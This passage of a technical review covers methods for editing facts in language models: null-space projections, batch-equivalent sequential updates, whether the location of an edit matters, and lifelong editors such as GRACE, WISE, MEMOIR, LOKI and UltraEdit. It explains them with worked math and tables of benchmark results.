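With four old keys at (1, 0) and one at (0, 0.1), K₀K₀ᵀ is diag(4, 0.01). The second eigenvalue is below the threshold, so P keeps the second direction and removes the first. If we ignore λ, an edit at the key (0.8, 0.6) with residual r produces the update r(0, 1.67). The update leaves the output for (1, 0) unchanged but moves the output for (0, 0.1) by 0.17r.

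*BetaEdit* measures the total change in the outputs for the old keys and calls it knowledge leakage. On Llama 3, AlphaEdit's leakage grew throughout 2,000 sequential edits and was often larger than MEMIT's. It was probably larger because AlphaEdit puts its whole update along weakly used directions, where MEMIT still penalizes changes.

Updates that are each confined by the projection can still do damage if they are combined badly. *FedAlphaEdit* (Sugawara and Okada, 2026) divided 5,000 edits to GPT-2 XL among ten simulated institutions, computed AlphaEdit updates separately for each, and merged them with a rule designed for MEMIT. Edit success was 79.7 percent and specificity was 60.2 percent, compared with 97.1 and 64.4 percent when one editor handled all the same facts. About 14 percent of the merged update, measured by norm, lay outside the space to which every separate update had been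 confined. For the same facts, a merging rule that matched AlphaEdit's formula restored specificity and closed most of the gap in edit success.

### What history terms add

A sequential editor can also protect the facts it has already written. In a history-regularized version of MEMIT, the update for edit t is

rₜkₜᵀ(C₀ + k₁k₁ᵀ + … + kₜkₜᵀ)⁻¹

where C₀ is the weighted covariance of the old keys, as before. Ordinary MEMIT includes only C₀ and the current key. With the earlier keys included, the update becomes smaller along directions that previous edits have used.

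History regularization preserves earlier edits, as expected, but it also preserves general abilities. *BetaEdit* offers an explanation for the second effect. If successive updates never point in opposing directions, history-regularized updates reinforce each other less than ordinary ones, so their sum has a smaller norm. To check that the earlier keys matter, and not just a stronger penalty, the study replaced them with keys from random other subjects and, separately, doubled the weight on the old knowledge. Both changes slowed the growth of the weights somewhat, but they made the edits noticeably less successful.

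The protection depends on edits having different keys. When *BetaEdit* took the key from the last token of the prompt, often a common word such as "is", instead of from the subject, the keys overlapped heavily. Llama 3 gave only 55 percent of the new answers after 300 edits, and it had collapsed by 2,000 edits even with history terms. With keys from the subject, it still gave 96 percent after 2,000 edits. Several edits about one subject would cause the same problem.

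The BetaEdit method restores the penalty for disturbing old keys and extends the projection to cover earlier edits. After 10,000 single edits to Llama 3, the model gave 73 percent of the new answers and scored 57 on MMLU. Removing either part reduced edit success to zero. But on GPT-J, more than 80 percent of the edits survived without either part, so the consequences of leakage vary by model.

### Making a sequence equal to a batch

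The same three researchers and three others then published *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* in November 2026, which derives an upper bound on how fast the weights can grow under each of several rules for adding updates. It assumes that no residual is longer than Cᵣ and no key is longer than Cₖ. It also assumes that the keys cover every direction, so that t of them add at least αt to the matrix being inverted, for some positive constant α.

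If an editor ignores earlier edits, the matrix it inverts does not grow with the number of edits. Each update can have a norm of up to Cᵣ/(2√λmin), where λmin is the smallest eigenvalue of the old keys' matrix. After t edits, the norm of the total change can be up to t times that limit.

If the editor includes earlier keys, the matrix it inverts grows with every edit, so the update at step t is at most CᵣCₖ/(αt). The total change after t edits is then at most (CᵣCₖ/α)(1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/t), which grows only as fast as the logarithm of t.

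A joint batch solution for t edits has the form BₜAₜ⁻¹, where Bₜ is the sum of the products rᵢkᵢᵀ and Aₜ is C₀ plus the sum of the products kᵢkᵢᵀ. Bₜ can grow in proportion to t, but Aₜ⁻¹ shrinks in proportion to 1/t. These effects cancel, so the bound on the solution's size stays at CᵣCₖ/α however many edits there are.

For example, suppose a weight matrix has a single weight, every key is 1, the old keys contribute 1 to the matrix being inverted, and every edit has the same residual r. After 10,000 edits, the weight has moved by 5,000r if the editor ignores earlier edits, by about 8.8r if it includes their keys, and by just under r if it matches the batch solution.

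Liu and colleagues derived their sequential rule from the joint batch formula. Write Δₜ for the total change after t edits. Then

ΔₜAₜ = Δₜ₋₁Aₜ₋₁ + rₜkₜᵀ

Since Aₜ₋₁ = Aₜ − kₜkₜᵀ, multiplying by Aₜ⁻¹ on the right gives

Δₜ = Δₜ₋₁ + (rₜ − Δₜ₋₁kₜ)kₜᵀAₜ⁻¹

Here rₜ is the residual relative to the original weights, and Δₜ₋₁kₜ is the change that earlier edits have already made to the output for the new key. Subtracting this change from rₜ stops the editor from making it twice. If an editor measures each residual against the current weights, the residual already includes this subtraction. The practical difference between the last two rules therefore also depends on how the software computes keys and residuals.

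Even rounding affects the result. Liu and colleagues implemented their rule in three mathematically identical ways. After 10,000 CounterFact edits to Qwen3-8B, the version that updated both the inverse matrix and the weights step by step gave 81.2 percent of the new answers. Recomputing the inverse each time raised this to 88.2 percent. Keeping running totals of A and B and recalculating the weights from the original ones gave 91.3 percent, the same as a joint batch.

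### Ten thousand edits, one at a time

The table shows results for this batch-equivalent version of MEMIT on Qwen3-8B with CounterFact. SST tests whether a model can judge the sentiment of a sentence, and NLI tests textual inference. All columns except the last two are percentages.

| Edits | Edit success | Generalization | Locality | MMLU | SST | NLI | Norm, layer 4 | Norm, layer 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
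| 1,000 | 98.8 | 54.4 | 11.3 | 72.5 | 83.0 | 83.5 | 170 | 181 |
| 5,000 | 95.7 | 51.6 | 9.9 | 72.5 | 84.0 | 83.0 | 193 | 185 |
| 10,000 | 91.3 | 49.0 | 8.8 | 70.5 | 81.5 | 80.5 | 212 | 189 |

General abilities hardly changed. Every ability score in the full results is a multiple of 0.5, which suggests about 200 questions per test. If so, the drop on MMLU is four questions and could easily be chance.

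The locality scores are much lower than the specificity scores of 70 or 80 percent in older CounterFact results, but they come from a stricter test. The older score only checks whether the model finds the right answer more probable than the edit's new object, whereas here the listed answer must be the model's most probable output. Most unedited models fail that test on most prompts. On the same kind of score, *BetaEdit* reports 14 to 15 percent for an unedited Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters and about 22 percent for Llama 3. Methods that don't change Llama 3's weights also reach 21.6 percent at most.

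The test cannot detect damage on the many prompts where the listed answer was never the model's first choice, so a score of 8.8 percent does not mean that editing destroyed 91 percent of the neighbouring facts. Liu and colleagues give no score for the unedited Qwen3-8B, but if it was near 14 or 15 percent, the edited model had lost roughly two-fifths of the answers that the test can detect. On Llama 3, a batch-equivalent version of AlphaEdit still scored 20.8 percent after 10,000 edits, so hardly any of these answers had changed.

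Other ways of adding the updates did much worse. Editors that ignored earlier edits ruined the models within a few hundred edits. History-regularized editors lasted for thousands, but with MEMIT the weight norm rose sharply at around 6,000 edits, as edit success and the SST score fell. Adding RECT, PRUNE or AdaEdit to a version of AlphaEdit without history terms delayed its collapse by only a few hundred edits. This agrees with the theory, in which trimming an update can make it smaller but does not change the worst-case growth rate. Liu and colleagues also blended the three rules in different proportions, and the blends had intermediate stability.

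These comparisons use the same models and facts and differ mainly in how the updates add up, so that difference must account for much of the loss of general ability. The comparisons are weaker evidence about neighbouring facts, where performance declined on Qwen3-8B even under the best rule.

The theory covers fewer cases than the experiments. Its bounds describe the worst case and assume that keys and residuals stay below fixed limits, which fails when a model is close to collapse. It also requires the edited keys to span every direction, but 10,000 keys cannot span the 14,336 dimensions of Llama 3's keys. On Qwen3-8B, the norm in layer 4 was still rising after 10,000 edits, though more slowly than at first.

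Liu and colleagues' rule matches a joint batch exactly only when it edits one layer, or several layers independently. In standard MEMIT, a change to one layer alters the keys in the layers above it. When the rule was applied to standard MEMIT with targets from the original model, edit success was 89.7 percent, compared with 92.1 percent for a joint batch. Recomputing the targets from the edited model raised edit success to 93.8 percent, but did not guarantee equivalence to a joint batch.

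The evidence on abilities is also limited. Liu and colleagues used four tests, all of which require short answers or classifications. None involves a long calculation or writing continuous text, even though mathematics was among the first abilities to fail in some earlier experiments.

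## Whether the place of the edit matters

The repairs in the last section change how an editor computes updates and adds them up, but editing also requires choosing which part of the model to change. If a model stored each fact in its own place, editing that place should work best and do the least harm to everything else. Researchers have tested this by making the same edits in different parts of a model.

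### Tracing scores and edit success

ROME edits layer 6 of GPT-J by default, but for many individual facts the causal tracing effect peaks in other layers, such as 1 to 3 or 16 to 20. *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, a study led by Peter Hase, tested whether edits work worse in layers where the tracing effect is small.

The researchers took 652 CounterFact facts that GPT-J completed correctly and edited each one separately in nine different layers. For every fact and layer, they compared two fractions:

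tracing effect = (P_restored − P_noised) / (P_clean − P_noised)

rewrite score = (P_after − P_before) / (1 − P_before)

The first gives the share of the original answer's lost probability that returns when five neighbouring feed-forward outputs are restored. The second gives the edit's effect on the new answer's probability as a share of the largest possible increase.

In layer 6, edits worked slightly worse where the tracing effect was stronger (a correlation of −0.13). In most other layers, the correlation was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7 percent of the variation in ROME's rewrite scores, and adding the tracing effect raised this to only 94.8 percent.

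The first of those percentages overstates the layer's importance. ROME's average rewrite score was above 96 percent in every tested layer except the last, so most of the variation probably came from that one layer. Because nearly all the other edits succeeded, there was also little variation left for tracing to explain. But tracing did hardly better on reworded prompts, adding 2.4 percentage points to the 27.9 percent of the variation that the layer explained. It also added almost nothing for the 74 facts whose tracing effects were concentrated in a few layers.

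The same data can be used to test whether editing the right place does less harm. The choice of layer explained 1.1 percent of the variation in how much single ROME edits damaged facts about CounterFact's neighbouring subjects, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 1.5 percent. The prompts about neighbouring subjects miss most of the damage to other facts about the edited subject. Edits to later layers generally caused less essence drift, measured roughly by how well the edited model predicted its own earlier descriptions of the subject.

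Replacing a fact may be too different from what tracing measures, so the researchers tried four other tasks, using prompts such as "Autonomous University of Madrid, which is located in". The table shows the percentage of variation in rewrite scores explained when they fine-tuned five neighbouring layers.

| Task | Goal | Layer alone | Layer and tracing |
|---|---|---|---|
| error injection | make "Sweden" probable | 77.5 | 77.7 |
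| tracing reversal | restore the answer given under noise | 75.1 | 75.2 |
| fact erasure | make "Spain" improbable | 69.8 | 70.0 |
| fact amplification | make "Spain" more probable | 42.4 | 43.6 |
| fact forcing | make "Spain" probable despite noise in the subject | 63.4 | 66.6 |

Fact forcing is the task that most closely imitates causal tracing, and it showed the largest gain from tracing of any task across the four editing methods. Even for this task, always editing an early-to-middle layer would have worked better than using the tracing results to choose the layer.

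### How an edit overrides a fact stored elsewhere

An edit can succeed in a layer other than the ones that produce the original answer, because every layer adds to the same hidden state and the answer depends on the total. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that layers 16 to 20 raise the score for "Paris" by 4, and an edit in layer 6 raises the score for "Rome" by 10. Probabilities depend on the exponentials of these scores, so "Rome" becomes about 400 times as probable as "Paris" (e⁶ ≈ 403), even though layers 16 to 20 have not changed.

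Real layers also respond to what earlier layers have added, so their contributions do not simply add up. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* offers overriding as a hypothesis, but notes that swapping a transformer's layers badly damages the model, which suggests that it should matter where information enters.

Benz and colleagues converted GPT-2 XL's hidden state after each layer into scores for possible next words and observed something like an override. Before editing, the first sign of South Africa among the top ten words for Elon Musk's birthplace came at layer 39. After a ROME edit in layer 17, "Germany" was already the top word by layer 24, so the new answer developed differently from the old one. Editing layer 7, which tracing had pointed to for this fact, gave a similar result.

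They also found that the traced layer depends on the wording. For three sentences about the Eiffel Tower being in Paris, tracing pointed to layers 16, 12 and 20. These are only a few examples, but a result that shifts by up to eight layers with the wording is a poor guide to where a model stores a fact.

### Successful edits as evidence of location

Researchers also argue the reverse, that if editing a component changes a behaviour, the component must encode that behaviour. *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (Wang and Veitch, 2025) tested this argument on truthfulness in Alpaca-7B, a version of LLaMA trained to follow instructions.

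The starting point was an existing method that trains a simple classifier, called a probe, on each of the model's 1,024 attention heads to distinguish true answers from false ones. It selects the 16 heads with the most accurate probes and shifts their outputs in the direction associated with true answers. Shifting the selected heads worked far better than shifting random ones, which seemed to show that the selected heads encode truthfulness. But the method uses the same internal data to choose the heads and to compute the shift, which could favour the selected heads.

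Wang and Veitch therefore used training to find a near-optimal change for each set of heads. Training the selected heads worked about as well as training all the heads, but training random sets of 16 often worked just as well. When they tried 24 random heads one at a time, five matched the result for all the heads, and none of the five had a very accurate probe. The selected heads had looked special mainly because the first editing method was poor.

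Fine-tuning on facts gives a similar result, although a model may encode truthfulness differently from a single fact. *Fine-tuning Done Right in Model Editing* (2025) reports separate tests of 160 locations in Llama 3 8B (five modules in each of 32 layers). Training nearly any of them made almost every edit succeed. The locations differed more in how well the edits generalized and how much general ability the model kept.

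Datta, Liu and Chhabra (2026), in *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them*, measured how much an editor gains by choosing a separate layer for each fact. They edited each fact at every layer with r-ROME, the corrected version of ROME, then compared the best layer for each fact with the best single layer for the whole dataset. On CounterFact, GPT-2 XL scored 98.7 percent with the single layer and 100 percent with individually chosen layers. The gap was larger on a dataset of biographies, where Gemma 3 12B scored 85.4 percent with the single layer and 93.0 percent with individually chosen layers. Picking the best layer after seeing the results also benefits from chance, so the real advantage is probably smaller.

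The best layers to edit were in different parts of different models, so the best place to edit seems to depend more on the model than on the fact. This may explain why tracing results averaged across facts can be useful even when results for individual facts are not. In tests by Datta and colleagues, layers chosen by tracing did better than random layers, but a gradient-based method did better still.

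Choosing a good layer mainly helped the new fact generalize. Compared with the average of three random layers, the gradient method raised success on reworded zsRE questions from 59.2 to 81.5 percent in GPT-2 XL and from 76.9 to 88.0 percent in Gemma 3. Locality fell by 1.6 and 2.5 points in those models and rose by 0.4 in Llama 2. Much of the spillover from these edits must therefore come from something other than a badly chosen layer.

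*Multiplicative Orthogonal Sequential Editing for Language Models* (2026) gives some evidence that choosing which layer to edit helps. On Llama 3 8B, editing a layer chosen by an algorithm worked better than editing ROME's preset layer, and editing the neighbouring layers as well worked better still. The last result could mean that knowledge is spread across layers, but spreading an update over several layers may help wherever the knowledge is.

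### Editing the layers that look facts up

The main defence of localization is that causal tracing finds the wrong components. Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanistic Unlearning*, distinguish two stages of recalling a fact. Early feed-forward layers look up information about the subject and add it to the hidden state, and later components extract the part needed for the answer. Tracing measures effects on the output, so it tends to select the later components. If an edit changes only those, the original fact remains in the model, which may still give it in answer to another kind of question.

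To find the lookup layers for athletes, Guo and colleagues trained probes to predict an athlete's sport from the hidden state after each layer. The probes' accuracy rose sharply between layers 2 and 7 in Gemma-7B, and between layers 2 and 8 in Gemma-2-9B and Llama 3 8B. For CounterFact, they first identified components that directly affected the answer, then the feed-forward blocks that supplied those components with information.

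They then fine-tuned different parts of the models to change or remove facts. In one test, they trained the models to forget that basketball players play basketball. The table gives the percentage of cases in which the models still gave the original answer, on ordinary and multiple-choice prompts, and their accuracy on other facts and MMLU. Attribution patching is a faster approximation of causal tracing.

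| Part trained | Original answer, ordinary prompt | Original answer, multiple choice | Other facts | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| causal tracing | 20.1 | 84.9 | 99.8 | 61.1 |
| attribution patching | 0.0 | 76.7 | 100.0 | 60.2 |
| lookup layers | 0.2 | 11.0 | 99.5 | 61.3 |
| random components | 95.2 | 82.2 | 98.0 | 61.2 |
| all feed-forward layers | 0.0 | 27.9 | 99.4 | 60.6 |
| whole model | 0.0 | 19.6 | 98.5 | 59.5 |

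Training the lookup layers worked best on multiple-choice questions. Training the whole model worked almost as well, and much better than training the components chosen by causal tracing. The poor result for random components is less informative, because Guo and colleagues used training settings they had tuned for causal tracing. Wang and Veitch's experiment showed that a place can look unsuitable when the edit made there is not the best possible one.

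Guo and colleagues also assigned false sports to 16 or 64 athletes. Edits in every location did about equally well on the training prompts, but on multiple-choice questions edits to the lookup layers outscored the others by more than 40 percent. They then retrained the edited models on the true sports of half the athletes and tested them on the other half. The models recovered up to 63 percent of the original answers after edits to traced components, but only about 20 percent after edits to lookup layers. Recovery after edits to the whole model or to random components was close to that for lookup layers.

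Probes of the edited models support the idea of overriding. After edits to components chosen by tracing, the probes could still read the original sport from the early layers in almost every case. After edits to lookup layers, they could read it much less often and detected the new sport earlier. A change in a later layer can therefore replace the answer to one kind of question while leaving the old fact available for other questions. A change to the lookup layers, however, affects the information all later layers receive.

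This is good evidence that location affects how thoroughly an edit replaces a fact, but the evidence that editing the lookup layers reduces side effects is weaker. Edits there caused slightly fewer errors on CounterFact's neighbouring facts, and MMLU scores in the basketball test differed by less than two points. The training also rewarded the models for preserving other facts and predicting ordinary text, which should have reduced damage wherever the edit was made.

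### Shallow and deep layers

The depth of the edit matters more when edits accumulate. Lin, Beigi and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating the Dual Facets*, used ROME to make 100 sequential edits from zsRE in the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, repeating the sequence in different layers. The unedited model scored 49.6 percent on CommonsenseQA. Editing layer 5, 10 or 15 severely damaged its performance within 20 edits, and in layer 5 the score fell to 20.6 percent, about what guessing would give. After all 100 edits in layer 20, the model still scored 46.3 percent.

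Editing even deeper layers also preserved high quiz scores but ruined the model's writing. Lin and colleagues measured this by having another language model calculate the perplexity of the first 20 tokens of each answer, with a penalty for repetition.

| Edited layer | 1 edit | 20 edits | 50 edits | 100 edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 7.6 | 14.3 | 13.9 | 14.0 |
| 10 | 7.2 | 28.6 | 81.1 | no answer |
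| 15 | 7.6 | 50.1 | 28.5 | 17,221 |
| 20 | 7.6 | 8.1 | 9.5 | 11.2 |
| 25 | 7.6 | 8.8 | 18.4 | 9,830 |
| 30 | 7.7 | 603 | 78.4 | 1,444 |

Only the first token of each answer counted in the quiz, which came with eight worked examples, so a model could choose the right option and then write nonsense. Only one of the six layers, layer 20, did well on both measures.

The layers may differ because of the size of the changes rather than what each layer stores. After many edits, the weights in layers 20, 25 and 30 stayed more similar to the originals than those in shallower layers. A few bad edits may also have had a large influence, since perplexity hardly rose during the first 14 edits to layers 5 and 10 but jumped by the twentieth. A different set of 100 facts might have given a different ranking.

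In newer models, edits to shallower layers score better on tests of unrelated facts. *LSTMem* (Shi, Yang and colleagues, 2026) edited Qwen3.5-2B by training small additions to its attention weights, with the same number of trainable parameters at each depth. It split 19,086 zsRE facts into sequences of up to 512 edits. *EtCon* (2025) reports a similar comparison for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, using edits to feed-forward layers followed by reward-based training. Scores are percentages.

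| Model | Edited layers | Edited prompt | Reworded prompt | Unrelated prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-2B | 1–8 | 56.9 | 51.6 | 94.4 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 9–16 | 63.2 | 60.1 | 92.7 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 17–24 | 64.8 | 63.6 | 74.6 |
| Llama 3 8B | 7–11 | 73.5 | 63.1 | 30.2 |
| Llama 3 8B | 12–16 | 78.1 | 58.3 | 24.1 |
| Llama 3 8B | 17–21 | 76.7 | 53.2 | 17.3 |

In both models, the deepest edits did the most damage to unrelated answers. The Qwen scores probably understate the usual damage, because Shi and colleagues also trained the model to answer the same unrelated question they used in the test. Each comparison used the same training settings at every depth, and those settings may suit some depths better than others.

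Layer 20 was the safest layer to edit in Llama 2 but was in the most damaging group in Llama 3, although both models have 32 layers. The studies used different editing methods and measured different harms, so they don't necessarily contradict each other. Early edits may disrupt more of the model's processing because their effects pass through more layers, while late edits may be more likely to alter unrelated answers because they act more directly on the output. No one has confirmed this explanation, and the results don't support a general rule that early or late edits are safer.

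The harm from an edit that covers several layers may not come from any single layer. *Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability to tell good evidence from bad* (2026) reports that no single layer of a MEMIT update was sufficient or necessary for the harm it measured.

### Separate places and separable facts

These results count against the view that editing tools do harm mainly because they aim at the wrong layer. Tracing an individual fact hardly predicted how much editing it would damage neighbouring facts, and choosing better layers did little to improve locality. The tools may still be crude in other ways, such as how they compute the change.

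The results also do not show that facts are inseparable from the rest of the model. A fact that depends on many layers can still be changed on its own if the combined change has little effect on the model's responses to other inputs. In Guo and colleagues' basketball test, the models kept at least 98 percent of the other sports facts whichever part of the model was trained, though only with explicit training to preserve them.

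A more direct test needs a model in which researchers already know where the facts are stored, because checking one localization method against another shows only whether the two agree. *LACUNA* (2026), a testbed for removing knowledge from language models, fixes which parameters will store the knowledge before the model is trained on the data. Researchers could then make the best possible edit to those parameters and, separately, to an equal number of others, and compare the damage.

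## Lifelong editing and its three-way trade-off

An editor that keeps a model's abilities intact can still fail over a long stream of edits. Each edit must apply to every rewording of its question (generalization), leave the answers to all other questions unchanged (locality), and survive all later edits (reliability). In *WISE*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) found that no earlier method did well on all three in a long sequence, and called this an "impossible triangle". Methods that changed the model's own weights lost locality, while those that stored edits outside the weights kept locality but lost generalization.

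### A threshold that is too narrow or too wide

Suppose an editor stores a vector for each edited question and applies the edit to any new question whose vector lies within a fixed distance of the stored one. The table gives made-up distances for an edit about who is chief executive of a company called Acme.

| Question | Distance | Should the edit apply? |
|---|---|---|
| Who is the chief executive of Acme? | 0 | yes |
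| Who is Acme's CEO? | 3 | yes |
| Who founded Acme? | 4 | no |
| Who runs Acme? | 6 | yes |
| What is the capital of Peru? | 20 | no |

With a radius of 1, the edit misses both rewordings. With a radius of 7, it reaches them but also changes the answer about the founder. No radius sorts all five questions correctly, because the founder question lies closer to the edit than one of the rewordings does. If "Who runs Acme?" lay at 3.5, a radius of 3.7 would. The trade-off depends on how well the vectors separate rewordings from other questions.

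A wide radius becomes riskier as edits accumulate. If each stored edit has an independent 0.1 percent chance of capturing a given unrelated question, the chance that at least one of 1,000 edits captures it is 63 percent (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰). Editors that write every fact into the same weights need no radius, but their edits interfere with each other.

### Edits kept outside the weights

GRACE stores each edit as a key, a value and a radius. At one chosen layer, it compares the hidden state of the last token with the nearest key. If the state falls within that key's radius, GRACE replaces the layer's output with the stored value. Otherwise, the model runs as usual. When a new edit falls within an existing radius but needs a different answer, GRACE shrinks the old radius and adds a new entry.

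These conflicts make the radii shrink exponentially as edits accumulate, until few rewordings fall inside them. Wang and colleagues tried starting radii of 1, 3, 10 and 500, and generalization stayed poor with all of them. They suspect that the last token's hidden state is a bad measure of meaning in models that predict the next word.

SERAC replaces the radius with a trained classifier, and a small separate model answers any question that the classifier assigns to an edit. Later studies often test DEFER, a reimplementation whose scores are only a rough guide to SERAC's. In DEFER, one network selects either the original model or a single-layer network trained on the edits.

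WISE puts the edits into a side memory, a copy of the second feed-forward matrix in one layer. It trains only the copy, W′, and leaves the original, W, alone. For each question, it computes

s = ‖a(W′ − W)‖

where a is the vector that enters the matrix, so s measures how far the copy's output departs from the original's. Training pushes s above 20 for edited questions and below 5 for unrelated ones. WISE records the smallest s among all the edited questions so far, and uses the copy for any new question that exceeds it.

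To stop later edits from overwriting earlier ones, WISE divides the stream of edits into groups, trains a different random 20 percent of the copy's weights for each group, and then merges the results. Any two selections share about 4 percent of the weights (0.2²). In a test with five groups and 1,000 edits, reliability was higher with some shared weights (73 percent) than with none (64 percent).

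The table gives these methods' reliability, generalization and locality on zsRE, in that order and in percent. The Llama 2 results come from the WISE experiments. The Llama 3 results come from *LOKI* (Eskandar, Sirera Perelló and colleagues, 2026), whose own method changes the original weights. Elastic weight consolidation is fine-tuning that limits changes to weights earlier edits relied on.

| Model | Method | 1 edit | 10 edits | 100 edits | 1,000 edits |
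|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | elastic weight consolidation | 96 / 95 / 2 | 82 / 76 / 1 | 83 / 74 / 8 | 76 / 69 / 8 |
| Llama 2 7B | GRACE | 99 / 36 / 100 | 96 / 16 / 100 | 96 / 15 / 100 | 93 / 8 / 100 |
| Llama 2 7B | DEFER | 68 / 58 / 56 | 65 / 47 / 36 | 20 / 12 / 27 | 3 / 3 / 74 |
| Llama 2 7B | WISE | 98 / 92 / 100 | 94 / 88 / 100 | 90 / 81 / 100 | 77 / 72 / 100 |
| Llama 3 8B | GRACE | 100 / 46 / 100 | 100 / 42 / 100 | 100 / 39 / 100 | 100 / 37 / 100 |
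| Llama 3 8B | DEFER | 82 / 86 / 68 | 66 / 67 / 45 | 33 / 32 / 100 | 31 / 31 / 100 |
| Llama 3 8B | WISE | 99 / 99 / 92 | 77 / 74 / 100 | 61 / 60 / 100 | 54 / 53 / 99 |
| Llama 3 8B | LOKI | 100 / 98 / 99 | 94 / 87 / 98 | 93 / 86 / 96 | 91 / 87 / 88 |

Unedited models already answer a little over a third of zsRE's questions correctly. GRACE's generalization of 37 percent after 1,000 edits to Llama 3 is therefore about what the model would score if the edits never applied to reworded questions. DEFER's perfect locality on Llama 3 probably means it had stopped applying edits at all, since its other two scores are also near the unedited level. On Llama 2, GRACE's generalization is 8 percent, well below the unedited level. Narrow radii alone cannot explain this, and some reworded questions may have matched the keys of other edits.

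WISE does much better on balance, but its router still improves locality while lowering reliability and generalization. When Wang and colleagues removed the part of the training that separates edited questions from unrelated ones, locality after 1,000 edits to Llama 2 fell from 100 to 72 percent, while reliability rose from 77 to 84 percent and generalization from 72 to 79 percent.

The perfect locality scores are also easier to achieve than they look, because a router could tell WISE's unrelated questions from the edited ones by style alone. The unrelated questions are search queries such as "who gets the golden boot if its a tie", while the edited questions follow zsRE's pattern, as in "Which continent is Berkner Island in?"

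### One set of columns for each edit

Wang, Dimitriadis and colleagues (2025), in *MEMOIR*, divide the side memory more finely. MEMOIR adds a matrix that starts at zero beside one of the model's own, and gives each edit a selection of its columns:

1. Average the vectors that enter the layer over all tokens of the edited prompt, and subtract the average for 100 irrelevant prompts.
2. Find the positions of the largest entries, then move them to new positions with a fixed random shuffle. The result is a mask, a list of the columns this edit may change.
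3. Train only those columns on the new answer, and store the mask.
4. For a new question, compute its mask and find the stored mask that shares the most columns with it. If the shared fraction reaches a threshold, use that edit's columns. Otherwise, use only the original matrix.

Similar prompts have mostly the same large entries, so a reworded prompt should get nearly the same mask as the edit. The shuffle moves changes away from entries that are large for many prompts, where edits would interfere with each other.

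MEMOIR still depends on a threshold. If a rewording shares 70 percent of an edit's columns and an unrelated question shares 15 percent, a threshold of 50 percent separates them, but 80 percent would exclude the rewording and 10 percent would admit the unrelated question. On Llama 3, the shared fractions for edited prompts, rewordings and unrelated prompts formed distinct peaks, so MEMOIR's masks seem to separate questions better than GRACE's distances. In the MEMOIR paper's tests, which ran to as many as 15,000 edits, MEMOIR had the best balance of the three scores after 1,000. Both methods keep their edits apart from the original weights, so MEMOIR's advantage over GRACE comes from a better way of comparing questions.

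### Returning to the original weights

LOKI and UltraEdit need no router, because they change the model's own matrices. For each fact, LOKI chooses a few layers, usually late ones, by estimating which layers' activity depends strongly on the model's output and weakly on its input. It then trains the second feed-forward matrix in those layers, allowing only changes Δ that satisfy WΔᵀ = 0.

This condition confines the change to the null space of W, the input directions that the matrix currently ignores. Such directions always exist because the matrix has more inputs than outputs. In Llama 3 8B, the matrix turns 14,336 numbers into 4,096, so it must ignore at least 10,240 directions. Finding them requires only the matrix, whereas AlphaEdit needs a large sample of old keys. Eskandar and colleagues report that collecting the statistics for AlphaEdit takes about 56 hours on one graphics card.

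However, LOKI's condition does not guarantee that old answers are preserved. Eskandar and colleagues prove that W maps a direction to zero if no training key had a component along it. Their proof assumes that the keys hardly changed during training and that the matrix's random starting weights contribute nothing in those unused directions. Preserving old answers would require the converse, that no old key has a component along a direction W maps to zero. For example, if W = (1, 0) and an old key is (1, 1), W maps the second direction to zero, so LOKI would allow the change Δ = (0, r). But this changes the old key's output from 1 to 1 + r.

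Adding the condition to the rest of LOKI still raised the three scores after 1,000 edits to Llama 3, from 83, 82 and 49 percent to 91, 87 and 88 percent. Because all three improved, the version without it had not reached the limit of any trade-off between them. Even with the condition, locality fell as edits accumulated, from 99 percent after one edit to 88 percent after 1,000, and to 82 percent on Mistral.

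Gu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *UltraEdit*, work at a much larger scale. For each fact, UltraEdit records a hidden state h and the gradient g, which indicates how a module's output should change to make the new answer more probable. It keeps a running mean and standard deviation for every number in h and g, and uses them to rescale both into h̃ and g̃. The intended change is v = −η‖h̃‖²g̃, where η is a constant. With the hidden states of a batch as the rows of H, and the intended changes as the rows of V, the update is

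Δ = (HᵀH + I)⁻¹HᵀV

This resembles MEMIT's formula, with the identity matrix I in place of the covariance of the old keys. Gu and colleagues argue that the rescaling makes that covariance close to I. The argument is incomplete, because rescaling each number separately does not remove the correlations between them, and H contains the original hidden states, not the rescaled ones.

The experiments give clearer support. Averaged over three models after 20,000 zsRE edits, reliability was 84.5 percent with the running statistics, 36.2 percent without rescaling, and 1.1 percent when the statistics stopped updating. An update that suits the original model can evidently ruin a model that earlier edits have changed.

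On Llama 3, UltraEdit's reliability and generalization were 90.1 and 87.4 percent after 20,000 zsRE edits, and 87.8 and 85.5 percent after 100,000. The third score, the percentage of unrelated questions the model answers correctly, was 49.5 after 20,000 edits and 46.7 after 100,000, while the unedited model scored only 38.9. This score is not comparable with WISE's or LOKI's locality because it doesn't measure whether the answers changed.

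This measure can rise for reasons that have nothing to do with preservation. Gu and colleagues also built a dataset of about 2 million facts from Wikidata. Llama 3's score on the unrelated questions rose from 27.2 percent before editing to 78.1 percent after all of these edits. The model may have learned the expected style of answer, and some of the "unrelated" facts may have been among the 2 million edits.

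### Half a million real changes

Most of these tests use isolated questions from a fixed dataset. WikiBigEdit, which Thede and colleagues introduced in 2025, contains 506,035 edits from real revisions to Wikidata over six months, in eight successive snapshots. Besides questions for the usual three scores, it has questions phrased for different personas and 17,541 examples that require several steps of reasoning.

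Gu and colleagues used it to compare UltraEdit with other methods on Llama 3. The table shows the percentage of correct answers, so the column for unrelated prompts again measures correctness, not whether editing changed the answers.

| Method | Edits | Edited prompt | Reworded prompt | Unrelated prompt | Several steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 24.9 | 35.5 | 38.9 | 26.4 |
| WISE | 17,000 | 34.1 | 32.3 | 28.9 | 21.2 |
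| AlphaEdit | 17,000 | 63.2 | 54.7 | 20.2 | 0.0 |
| UltraEdit | 17,000 | 79.6 | 73.5 | 48.5 | 35.6 |
| UltraEdit | 500,000 | 69.0 | 63.6 | 52.3 | – |

The unedited model's 24.9 percent may be a misprint, because the other models' scores on edited and reworded prompts differ by about a point.

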